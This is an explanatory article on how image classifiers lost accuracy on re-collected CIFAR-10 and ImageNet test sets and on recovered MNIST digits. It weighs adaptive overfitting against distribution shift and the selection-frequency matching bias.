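# Accuracy on re-collected test sets, adaptive overfitting, and whether repeated retraining leaves models suboptimal

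## What does it mean to tune or retrain a model, and what can a new test set reveal?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "frog" or "truck". It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. Its developers estimate how often it will be right by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of its training. A good test score is supposed to mean that the classifier will do about as well on new photographs of the same kind.

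In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked that assumption for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used image collections. For each, they built a re-collected test set, a new one made by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Every model they tried lost accuracy on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

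One possible cause was that researchers had spent almost ten years adjusting their models while checking the results on the same test images, so the models might have come to suit those images in particular. More broadly, people adjust and retrain models all the time, and a model that goes through many such rounds could end up worse than it needs to be. Whether that happens depends on the kind of retraining and on what the model is compared with.

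### Training, tuning and testing

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers using many adjustable values called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step so that the network makes fewer mistakes on the training set. Developers also choose settings that training doesn't change, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step (the learning rate) and the number of steps. Tuning means trying several combinations of these settings and keeping the one that works best.

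To compare combinations fairly, developers need labelled examples from outside the training set, and the usual advice is to set aside a validation set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, still count a validation set as development data, because it has influenced the choice of model. They reserve the word "test" for data that played no part in development. The University of Cambridge's course page *Dataset splitting* gives an example of what can go wrong when developers use test data to make choices. An existing method gets 68 of 100 test items right, and a newcomer's method gets 64. If the newcomer keeps changing settings and retesting until the new method wins, the improvement may well be due to luck.

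A benchmark is a shared dataset, usually split into fixed training and test sets, on which researchers compare their scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant way to evaluate models, and the case for a new method rests largely on beating the best earlier score. This encourages researchers to use the same test set repeatedly. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht quote a well-known textbook's advice to keep the test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but observe that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. They trace the worry about such reuse to a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called repeated refinement against the same data "training on the testing data".

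ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs, but the name usually refers to the subset used in a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs for 1,000 categories from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check them. The standard 2012 version has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers never released the test labels, and teams could submit predictions to a server only a limited number of times. The validation labels were released, and researchers could test on those images as often as they liked, so most papers report accuracy on them.

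In practice, then, ImageNet's validation set serves as its test set, and Recht and colleagues set out to copy it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, scores the model on this set after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scores best.

CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats, frogs and ships. Of these images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers published it in 2009, after paying students to pick suitable pictures from Tiny Images, a larger and messier collection. Experiments on it take little computing power, which made it a favourite for trying out ideas. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to the Max Planck Institute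 for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Each may have involved many unreported trials, so if tuning against a test set makes scores unreliable, the effect is likely to appear on CIFAR-10.

### Three processes called retraining

Researchers working on a benchmark repeatedly check a model's test score, change the design or hyperparameters, and try again. Each model may be trained only once, but the cycle of testing and choosing repeats. Fresh data from the same source can show how much this cycle has inflated the score. If the chosen model scores 90% on the familiar test set and 88% on new images drawn in exactly the same way, then, chance aside, two points of its score came from the choosing. This is called adaptive overfitting. Besides inflating the score, it can lead researchers to discard a better model.

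A company that runs a spam filter receives new messages every week, and its engineers may continue training the existing model on them instead of starting again from random weights. Starting from the previous weights is called a warm start. Fine-tuning is similar, in that a developer takes a model trained on a broad dataset and trains it further on a narrower one. Hardt and Recht note that ImageNet is often used this way in real applications, for the first stage of training on a task with other categories. After many updates, such a model might be worse than one trained from scratch on all the data gathered so far, so the model trained from scratch is the baseline for comparison.

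A deployed model sometimes changes the data its successor will learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains on its own loan records, it fits the new model to outcomes that the previous one helped cause. A fixed test set is a poor standard here because each model changes the data. A better standard is the model with the lowest error on the data that results from its own deployment, and retraining can converge to a model with higher error than that.

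The re-collected test sets provide direct evidence only about tuning models against a fixed test set. In their main comparison, Recht and colleagues ran existing models, already trained where possible, on new photographs. They did not first update the models on those photographs, and no deployed model was influencing the data in a feedback loop. A drop in accuracy under those conditions is not evidence that repeated updating makes a model worse.

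### What a drop in accuracy is made of

Statisticians treat a test set as a random sample from a distribution, which here means all the labelled photographs the collection procedure could have produced. A model's population accuracy is its accuracy over that whole distribution. Nobody can observe it directly, so the test score serves as an estimate.

Recht and colleagues work with error, the share of wrong answers. Write S for the old test set and D for its distribution, S′ and D′ for the new ones, and L for the model's error on each. Then

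L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The equation holds because the middle quantities cancel. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the second is the distribution gap, and the third is sampling error (the paper's term is "generalization gap"). A bracket is negative when it makes the new result look worse than the old one. The examples below reverse the signs, so a positive value means a loss of accuracy.

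To illustrate the adaptivity gap, suppose a team trains 20 variants of a model, all with a population accuracy of 87%, and compares them on 10,000 test images. Their scores will vary around 87% by chance, with a standard deviation of about a third of a point. If the variants make mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87.6%, and the team will report that score. On new images from the same distribution, the chosen model will score about 87%, without the extra 0.6 points.

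Real variants tend to fail on the same images, so the best score among them owes less to luck. But a team that uses each result to design the next attempt can overfit the test set more than one that picks from a fixed list. The extreme case is training on the test images themselves. When Fregonara and colleagues did this deliberately, every architecture they tried scored 100% on its CIFAR-10 test images, a score that is useless for predicting accuracy on new images. The adaptivity gap also includes some ordinary chance, because the old test set is only a sample, and accuracy on it would differ slightly from the population accuracy even if nobody had tuned anything.

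The distribution gap comes from a difference in the data collected, not from tuning. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of clear photographs and 55% of awkward ones, where the object is small or half hidden. If the old procedure collects 80% clear photographs, the population accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87%. If the new procedure collects only 60% clear photographs, it is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 55 = 79%. Accuracy falls by eight points even though the model is unchanged and every label may still be correct.

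A difference of this kind between two sources of data is called a distribution shift, and small decisions about search terms, dates or instructions to annotators can cause one. ImageNet already has a shift between its training images, which came from several search engines, and its validation images, which came almost entirely from Flickr.

Sampling error arises because the images in a new test set are drawn at random. Each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so the score varies like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. With n images and a population accuracy p, its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images. About 95% of scores fall within two standard deviations of p, so Recht and colleagues give a margin of at most one point either way for ImageNetV2, their re-collected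 ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. At 99.99% confidence, the margin is still at most two points. For their 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, the 95% margin is slightly wider, about 1.3 points at an accuracy of 90%.

In the running example, the model might score 78.6% on the new images instead of 79%. The total drop from 87.6% to 78.6% is nine points: 0.6 from adaptivity, 8 from the difference in distribution and 0.4 from sampling.

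Halving the sampling error would take four times as many images. A larger ImageNetV2 would also have required photographs from a longer period, which Recht and colleagues feared would widen the distribution gap. A margin of one point was small enough to study drops of more than ten points. The margin stays small even when many models are evaluated on the same test set. Hardt and Recht show that for k models fixed in advance, the largest sampling error among them grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k. This guarantee requires the new images to be independent of the models, so Recht and colleagues ran no classifier on their new CIFAR-10 images until they had finished collecting them.

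### Why one model is not enough

Sampling error is therefore easy to rule out as the main cause, but the adaptivity and distribution gaps are hard to separate. For a single model, the researchers can measure the old and new scores but not either population accuracy. Setting sampling error aside, a drop of 8.6 points could be 0.6 points from adaptivity and 8 from the change in distribution, or the reverse, and the two scores would be the same.

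Comparing older and newer models can help show whether tuning against the test set produced the rising scores. Newer models have presumably had more of this tuning, because their designers built on what earlier teams learned from the test set. If tuning produced the rise, newer models should keep less of their advantage over older ones on new images. The following numbers are invented to show the contrast.

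| Model | Old test set | New test set, if the images are merely harder | New test set, if tuning produced much of the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Middle | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Late | 80% | 70% | 58% |

On the old images, the late model is 20 points more accurate than the early one. On the new images, it keeps the whole lead if they are merely harder, but only 8 points of it if the later gains came largely from tuning. In a graph of new accuracy against old, the first case gives a straight line with a slope of one, and the second gives a curve that flattens towards the right. In the worst case, the curve would become level or even fall, and researchers would report progress every year while population accuracy did not improve.

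The inference could fail if newer models handle the changed images so much better than older ones that their robustness hides a growing adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues also point out that tuning might contribute roughly the same number of points to the accuracy drop of every model, old or new. The graph would then be a straight line with no flattening, and that contribution would look just like a distribution gap. Detecting it would probably take a second test set split off at random from the original collection and kept hidden for years, so that the distribution gap is zero by design. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for either ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

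## How much accuracy did models lose when test sets were collected again?

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new CIFAR-10 test set and tested 30 models on it. In 2019 they did the same for ImageNet and added newer models to the CIFAR-10 comparison. Both times they tried to approximate a second draw from the original source, so they spent most of their effort matching details that might make the new images easier or harder than the old ones.

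### Collecting CIFAR-10 again

CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 nouns. The collection's makers typed each noun into several search engines and kept 1,000 to 2,500 results for each, many of which have little to do with the word. Each CIFAR-10 class draws on its own mix of these nouns. The most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new airplane class full of ordinary airliners would not have matched the original.

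To recover the mix of subjects, the researchers found the exact copy of each CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images and noted its keyword. They kept the 25 most common keywords in each class. These 250 keywords cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out rarer keywords, which might have filled the new test set with subjects that rarely appeared in the training data.

In the original project, students picked the images and researchers checked them. Two of the replication's authors took over these roles. One followed the original written instructions to pick about 9,000 candidates from the unused pictures, and studied the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword before choosing new ones. The other removed any candidates that were unclear or broke the rules. They then sampled at random from the rest, keeping each keyword's share almost exactly the same as in the original test set. For example, "tabby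 cat" accounts for 1.78% of both test sets. They also removed near-duplicates, because a model can get a near copy of a training picture right from memory. To find them, they checked the ten closest matches of every new image by eye.

They stopped at about 2,000 images because some keywords had few good pictures left, and they might have had to accept odd ones to build a larger set.

The original team was less strict about duplicates. About 800 of the 10,000 old test images are near copies of other CIFAR-10 images, and most classifiers get 99% to 100% of them right. Recht and colleagues calculate that leaving out the near copies would lower the score of a model with 93% accuracy on the old test set by only about 0.6 points.

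### Collecting ImageNet again

For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr with the synonyms that define each category. They began with photographs taken and uploaded in the year after 10 July 2012, when the organisers released that year's dataset. They did not search the original period because the ImageNet team might already have used up the best pictures from those years, and near copies of its images would have been hard to spot. The drawback of a later period was that what people photograph might have changed. Where a category had too few results, they widened the search, in some cases to a second year.

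They sorted the results by upload date. Flickr can also sort by relevance, but that ranking may depend on classifiers trained on ImageNet, and would then favour pictures they already recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged the candidates, as in the original project. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the definition of one category and ticked the images that showed it. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who ticked it. For example, a photograph that eight out of ten workers tick in the grid for "English foxhound" has a selection frequency of 0.8.

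The ImageNet papers do not state how much agreement the original team required for each category, and nobody could rehire the workers from 2010 to 2012. Recht and colleagues therefore hid at least six old validation images in every grid, which let them measure the selection frequency of old and new images with the same workers. Selection frequency varied widely between categories. It tended to be between 0.8 and 1.0 for images of African elephants, but was much lower for "nail" (the fastener) because workers confused it with fingernails.

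For each category, the researchers sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. The resulting version, called MatchedFrequency, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the old images. They then checked every image by hand and replaced those that were wrong, blurred or duplicated, repeating this until nothing changed, which took 33 rounds. In one round they found that about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, and they replaced some of these with pictures of live sharks. Such choices are partly subjective, but they did not cause the loss of accuracy. When the researchers later tested a ResNet, a widely used type of network, on the successive drafts, its accuracy rose by about four points during the reviewing.

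The researchers used a trained network's internal features to help find near-duplicates, but they did not measure any model's accuracy on the new test set until it was final. Measuring accuracy earlier might have led them to keep or drop images according to what existing models could recognise.

### Large losses, little change in rank

The 2019 comparison covered 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. Most were convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images. The comparison also included random features on CIFAR-10 and Fisher vectors on ImageNet, older methods that convolutional networks had displaced.

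| Test | Model | Old images | New images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, weakest version | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on old images) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
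| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, weakest version | 21.2% | 15.0% | 6.2 |

The loss of 11 to 14 points usually reported for ImageNet refers to the convolutional networks, whose exact losses ranged from 10.3 to 13.6 points. The three Fisher vector models lost between 6 and 11 points.

Researchers also report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts a model as right if the correct category is among its top five predictions. By this measure, PNASNet fell from 96.2% to 90.1%. The best entries in the ImageNet competition scored 89% on its test images in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equaled about five years of progress.

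The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test sets as on the old ones. No CIFAR-10 model moved by more than four places out of 34, and no ImageNet model by more than five out of 67. Many of the swaps were between models too close in accuracy to tell apart. The four best ImageNet models, for example, scored within half a point of each other on the old images and within about a tenth of a point on the new ones, far less than the sampling error. Someone using the old test sets to choose between two clearly different models would have chosen well, even though both scores were too high.

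Measuring the CIFAR-10 drop in accuracy points makes the best models look better than comparing error rates does. PyramidNet lost 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The weakest random-features model lost 15.4 points, but its error rate did not quite double.

### The fitted lines

When Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against old, the models lay close to a straight line. With accuracy in per cent, the lines are

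CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. The first study, which used fewer models, found a slope of 1.62 for CIFAR-10.

For two ImageNet models that score 70% and 80% on the old images, the formula gives 1.11 × 70 − 20.2 = 57.5% and 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new ones. Both lose more than 11 points, but the stronger model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1. The effect is larger on CIFAR-10, where the best network in the 2018 study led a standard ResNet by about four points on the old images and about eight on the new ones.

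Growing overfitting would have made the slope less than one, but it was greater than one on both datasets. Even some very small gains on the old images carried over to the new ones. Cutout, which alters the training images, added only 0.12 points to one network's accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images but about 1.5 points on the new ones.

The slope cannot rule out a loss that all models share. If years of tuning had added three points to every model's score on the old ImageNet images, three of the 11.3 points that ResNet-152 lost would be due to tuning and the other 8.3 to the new images. The slope would still be 1.11, because adding the same amount to every model's old score changes only the constant in the formula.

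As a partial check, Recht and colleagues divided 250,000 ImageNet training images into five groups of 50,000 and trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out one group for testing and adding the old validation images to the training data in its place. If the old score was too high because designers had tuned to the validation images, the network should have done worse on the held-out groups. Its top-5 accuracy was 92.5% on the validation images and between 92.5% and 92.7% on every held-out group, compared with 84.7% on the new test set. A similar check on CIFAR-10 gave the same result. This makes it unlikely that such tuning raised all models' scores by a large amount, though it isn't conclusive, because the held-out groups came from the training images, which designers also tune their models to do well on.

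### Three versions of the new ImageNet test set

The researchers also built two other test sets of 10,000 images each from the same Flickr candidates. For Threshold0.7, they drew ten images per category from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images in each category with the highest selection frequency. They checked both sets by hand, as they had with MatchedFrequency.

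| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old images, in points | Accuracy of ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | 67.0% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | 75.3% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | 80.3% |

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images. On the new ones, it scored eleven points lower or two points higher, depending on which correctly labelled photographs the researchers took from the same pool. The average difference between TopImages and MatchedFrequency is about 14 points, as wide as the whole range of old scores among the convolutional networks, excluding AlexNet and two small networks built to match it. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how the researchers used the workers' answers, but on all three versions the models lie near a straight line when their new scores are plotted against their old ones.

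Most later work uses the MatchedFrequency version. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 classifiers average 72% on it, about what the best models of 2018 scored.

Selection frequency is clearly related to how hard an image is for a classifier. On MatchedFrequency, average accuracy was about 20 points lower on images that only 40% to 60% of workers had ticked than on the whole set. But selection frequency doesn't explain the drop by itself. Workers ticked the MatchedFrequency images slightly more often than the old ones, so by this measure the new images should have been no harder. When Recht and colleagues compared old and new images within the same band of selection frequency, accuracy was still lower on the new ones, by about 20 points in the middle bands and 5 to 10 in the highest and lowest.

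Later studies have questioned how much of the drop comes from real mistakes by the models. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels are wrong and that such problems carry over into test sets derived from it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to new images with more than one valid label.

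### How harder images can produce a straight line

It is not obvious why dozens of different models lie so close to one line. Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which this happens, but they present it as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

We assume that every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s. A classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This probability is Φ(0), or 50%, when skill equals difficulty, and Φ(1), or about 84%, when skill exceeds difficulty by one unit. We also assume that the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ².

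A classifier's accuracy on the test set is the average of Φ(s − τ) over all its images. To work it out, let Z be a random number from a standard bell curve. Then Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z is at most s − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ is at most s. The sum of two independent bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve. In this case its mean is μ and its variance is σ² + 1. So

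accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on what statisticians call the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Write z₁ for a classifier's probit score on the old test set and z₂ for its score on the new one:

z₁ = (s − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + 1)

z₂ = (s − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Solving the first equation for s and substituting the result into the second gives

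z₂ = u × z₁ + v, where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The skill s no longer appears, and u and v depend only on the two test sets. All classifiers therefore lie on the same straight line, and since u is positive, they rank in the same order on both test sets. If the new images are harder on average, v is negative.

If the new images are harder but their difficulties are as spread out as before, then u = 1 and every classifier loses accuracy. With v = −0.35, the probit score of a classifier with 80% accuracy on the old images drops from 0.84 to 0.49, which corresponds to 68.8% accuracy on the new images. A classifier with 70% falls to 56.9%. Both results are within a percentage point of what the ImageNet line gives. A classifier with 95% falls only to 90.2%.

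In this example, the stronger classifiers lose fewer points even though the images became harder by the same amount for all classifiers. A slope above one can therefore result solely from measuring accuracy in ordinary percentages. Recht and colleagues describe the slopes as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy, but the slopes by themselves do not establish this.

On the probit scale, the results are also slightly more compatible with overfitting that grows as accuracy rises. The slope on this scale is about 0.94 between AlexNet and PNASNet, the weakest and strongest convolutional networks on the old ImageNet images. If the slope were exactly one, PNASNet would have scored 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. This 1.5-point gap might come from tuning or from greater variation in the difficulty of the new images, and it is small compared with the total drop of more than ten points.

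The data favour the probit scale. The linear fit to untransformed ImageNet accuracies predicts that the weakest Fisher vector model would score only 3.3% on the new test set, but it scored 15.0%. On the probit scale, one line fits all 67 models, whose accuracies on the original test set range from 21% to 83%.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty for classifiers, and the same images may not be difficult for people. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the CIFAR-10 images that models most often got wrong, roughly the hardest 5% of each test set. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old ones. This is weak evidence because the experiment included only 115 new images, but it gives no sign that the new test set was harder for people.

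### The lost MNIST digits

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have no hidden second test set from the original data collection, but MNIST, a 1994 dataset of handwritten digits, had something close to one by accident.

The makers of MNIST took their digits from a larger archive at NIST, the American standards institute, and prepared 60,000 for training and 60,000 for testing. They released only 10,000 of the test digits, possibly because the computers of the time were slow, and the other 50,000 were lost. Researchers tested on the same 10,000 for twenty-five years. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost 50,000 in *Cold Case*.

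The archive still existed, but the program that had cropped, shrunk and centred the digits was lost. The researchers had two published paragraphs describing it and an old piece of code for resizing images. They wrote a first version, then repeatedly matched its output to the MNIST training digits, looked at the worst matches and corrected the program. They used only training digits for this, so the test digits did not influence the corrections. In the end, all but 147 of the 60,000 training digits lined up with the originals without a shift, and those 147 were off by one pixel.

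To check their reconstruction, they tested LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on the official 10,000 test digits and on the reconstructed versions of the same digits. Its error rate was 0.82% on the official digits and 0.81% on the reconstructed ones. Any larger difference on the 50,000 recovered digits would therefore be unlikely to come from flaws in the reconstruction.

| Model trained on MNIST | Error on the official 10,000 digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
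|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Simple neural network with 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested, a combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did worse on the recovered MNIST digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points. Because MNIST error rates are so low, relative changes give a fairer comparison with CIFAR-10. LeNet-5's error rate rose by about a third on the recovered digits. On the re-collected CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-110's error rate more than doubled, from 6.5% to 14.8%.

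Even the small increase in error on MNIST may not all be due to tuning. For six of the seven models in the table, the margins of error of the two results overlap. The error rose for all seven, but these results are not independent, because every model was tested on the same 10,000 official digits and would have benefited if those happened to be slightly easy. The nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit using the most similar training digits, has very little to tune, yet its error also rose by 0.24 points.

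The official digits are also not a perfectly random sample of the 60,000. About half form a consecutive run from the archive, written by only 48 people, though Yadav and Bottou note that these digits are very clean and contribute little to the error. The match is still much closer than collecting new photographs could achieve, and it limits the combined effect of tuning and chance to a few tenths of a point. It cannot show how much tuning might have raised all models' accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder task.

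The models' ranking again stayed the same, apart from swaps between models with nearly equal scores, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-11. The best model on the official digits was also the best on the recovered ones. For nearest neighbours and support vector machines, the best hyperparameters were the same on both sets. For the simple neural network, the best size was 700 hidden units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 did about equally well.

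Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing models on the same digits. If the test set happens to be easy, both models score higher, and the difference between their scores changes little. In their example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 digits. The first alone misclassifies 40 digits, the second alone misclassifies 10, and both misclassify another 160. By their calculation, this is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the second classifier is better, even if the comparison is one of 4,545 on the same test set. Estimates of each classifier's error rate become unreliable much sooner. After only 50 experiments, the first classifier's 2% has a margin of error of half a percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish it from the second's 1.7%.

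## Why did accuracy fall when the collection procedure was copied?

The recovered MNIST digits came from the same archive as the official ones, and error rates hardly changed. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had to find new photographs and new workers to judge them, and every convolutional network lost more than ten points of accuracy. Their leading explanation was that people had judged the images slightly differently. The choice of workers, their pay and the form of the task can all affect which photographs are included, and many ImageNet categories have no exact definition.

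Later researchers have proposed more specific causes. Random variation in the workers' answers may have let harder photographs through. More of the new photographs may show several categories or have the wrong label. Most of these explanations concern steps that only the ImageNet replication involved, so CIFAR-10 has to be considered separately.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined the step meant to make the new images as clear as the old ones. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets by selection frequency, the share of workers who tick an image as showing its category. Similarly, medical researchers repeating a drug trial for a disease that depends on age choose patients whose ages match those in the first trial, so that they can compare the results.

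An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Unlike a patient's age, it can't be observed directly and has to be estimated, here from about ten workers per image. A measured frequency of 0.7 means that seven out of ten workers ticked the image, but another ten might have produced 0.5 or 0.9.

Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and, to match pile A, picks the coins in pile B that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. It is still fair, so ten more flips would give about five heads. The original flips can't reveal that the selected coins differ from those in pile A, because the person used those same flips to select them.

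The old ImageNet photographs resemble pile A because the original team had already filtered them, so most have a high true frequency. The Flickr candidates had not been filtered this way and included many poor examples. If an old image and a candidate both measure 0.7, the candidate's result is more likely to be due to luck. Matching by measured frequency therefore selects new images whose true frequencies are lower on average, even though the workers' errors are as likely to raise a measurement as to lower it.

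A toy model shows how large the effect can be. In it, the true frequencies s of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Those of the old images follow one with parameters α + 1 and β, which gives more weight to higher values. If α and β are both 2, the average frequency is 0.5 for the candidates and 0.6 for the old images.

Each of n workers ticks an image with probability s. The researchers then accept a candidate with k ticks in proportion to how common k ticks are among the old images, divided by how common they are among the candidates. For these distributions, that ratio is

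weight = (k + α) / (n + α + β) × (α + β) / α

With ten workers and α = β = 2, the weight is (k + 2)/7. A candidate with true frequency s receives 10s ticks on average, so its average weight is (10s + 2)/7. If the researchers knew s exactly, they would use the ratio of the two Beta curves, which is 2s. The weight they actually give can be split into two parts:

(10s + 2)/7 = 10/14 × 2s + 4/14 × 1

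The 2s is the correct weight. A weight of 1 for every candidate would mean no filtering at all. The new test set is therefore a mixture in which 10/14, or 71%, has the intended frequencies and 4/14, or 29%, looks like the unfiltered candidates. The general formula of Engstrom and colleagues is

new set = n/(n + α + β) × intended + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × unfiltered

In this example, the average true frequency of the new set is 0.57 instead of 0.6. With 40 workers per image, the unfiltered share would fall to 9%, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero. Engstrom and colleagues chose these distributions for illustration, so 29% is not an estimate for ImageNetV2.

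### Measuring the frequencies again

If any of the new images scored well by luck, their scores should fall when new workers judge them. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the task with 40 workers per image. Each grid of 48 pictures contained ten old images, ten new ones from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr pictures and six from other categories. The workers weren't told which was which.

The workers ticked the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, a gap of 4.5 points. In the original experiment, workers had ticked the new images slightly more often than the old ones, 73% of the time compared with 71%.

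Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record on earlier tasks. Better workers should raise the figures for old and new images alike, so this is unlikely to have created the difference between them. To be sure, Engstrom and colleagues also went back to the answers that Recht and colleagues had collected:

- They rebuilt the new test set using five workers' answers per image instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise was the cause.
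- They matched on five answers per image and kept the others aside. The five answers gave the chosen images an average frequency 2 to 3 points higher than the other answers did.
- They used the answers they had kept aside to remove weak candidates, and then matched as before. Models scored higher on the resulting images, although the frequencies used for matching were the same.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how much this had lowered accuracy by calculating how well each model would do on ImageNetV2 if the new images had the same true frequencies as the old ones. As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 80% of the clear new images right and 40% of the unclear ones. If 60% of the new images are clear, it scores 64%. If 75% of the old images are clear, using that proportion instead gives the model an adjusted score of 70%.

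| How the true frequencies were estimated | Average drop left, in points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 |
| The 40 workers' answers as they stand | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

Forty answers still contain some noise, so the 5.7-point figure has a milder form of the original bias. The jackknife, a standard way to reduce such a bias, leaves out one worker's answer at a time, measures how far the result moves, and extrapolates to an unlimited number of workers. Here it probably corrects too little, because the bias does not shrink at quite the rate the method assumes. The last estimate represents the true frequencies as a mixture of three Beta distributions, and each model's accuracy as a smooth function of those frequencies.

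The size of the effect depends on the statistical method, but even the simplest adjustment removes about half of the drop. The last adjustment removes 8.1 of the 11.7 points, and that might still be too little, because some workers tick more freely than others whatever the picture, and the calculation leaves out this extra noise. The old images had also passed judging by both the original workers and the replication's workers, while the new images had passed only the replication's, so some of the new images might have failed by the original workers' standards.

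The correction does not change the fact that the classifiers misclassified more of the new photographs, but it gives a reason why these photographs were harder even though they were chosen to be as clear as the old ones. It also fits an odd result in the original study, where models did worse on new images than on old ones with the same measured frequency. If luck raised the measured frequencies of new images more often than those of old ones, the new images were less clear than the old ones they were compared with.

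The adjustment also weakens one argument against overfitting. Across the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.13 ± 0.05 points on the new ones. After the adjustment, this slope was 1.01 ± 0.09. Better models may therefore gain no more on the new images than on the old ones, but a slope of one is still no sign of growing overfitting.

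### Photographs with several right answers

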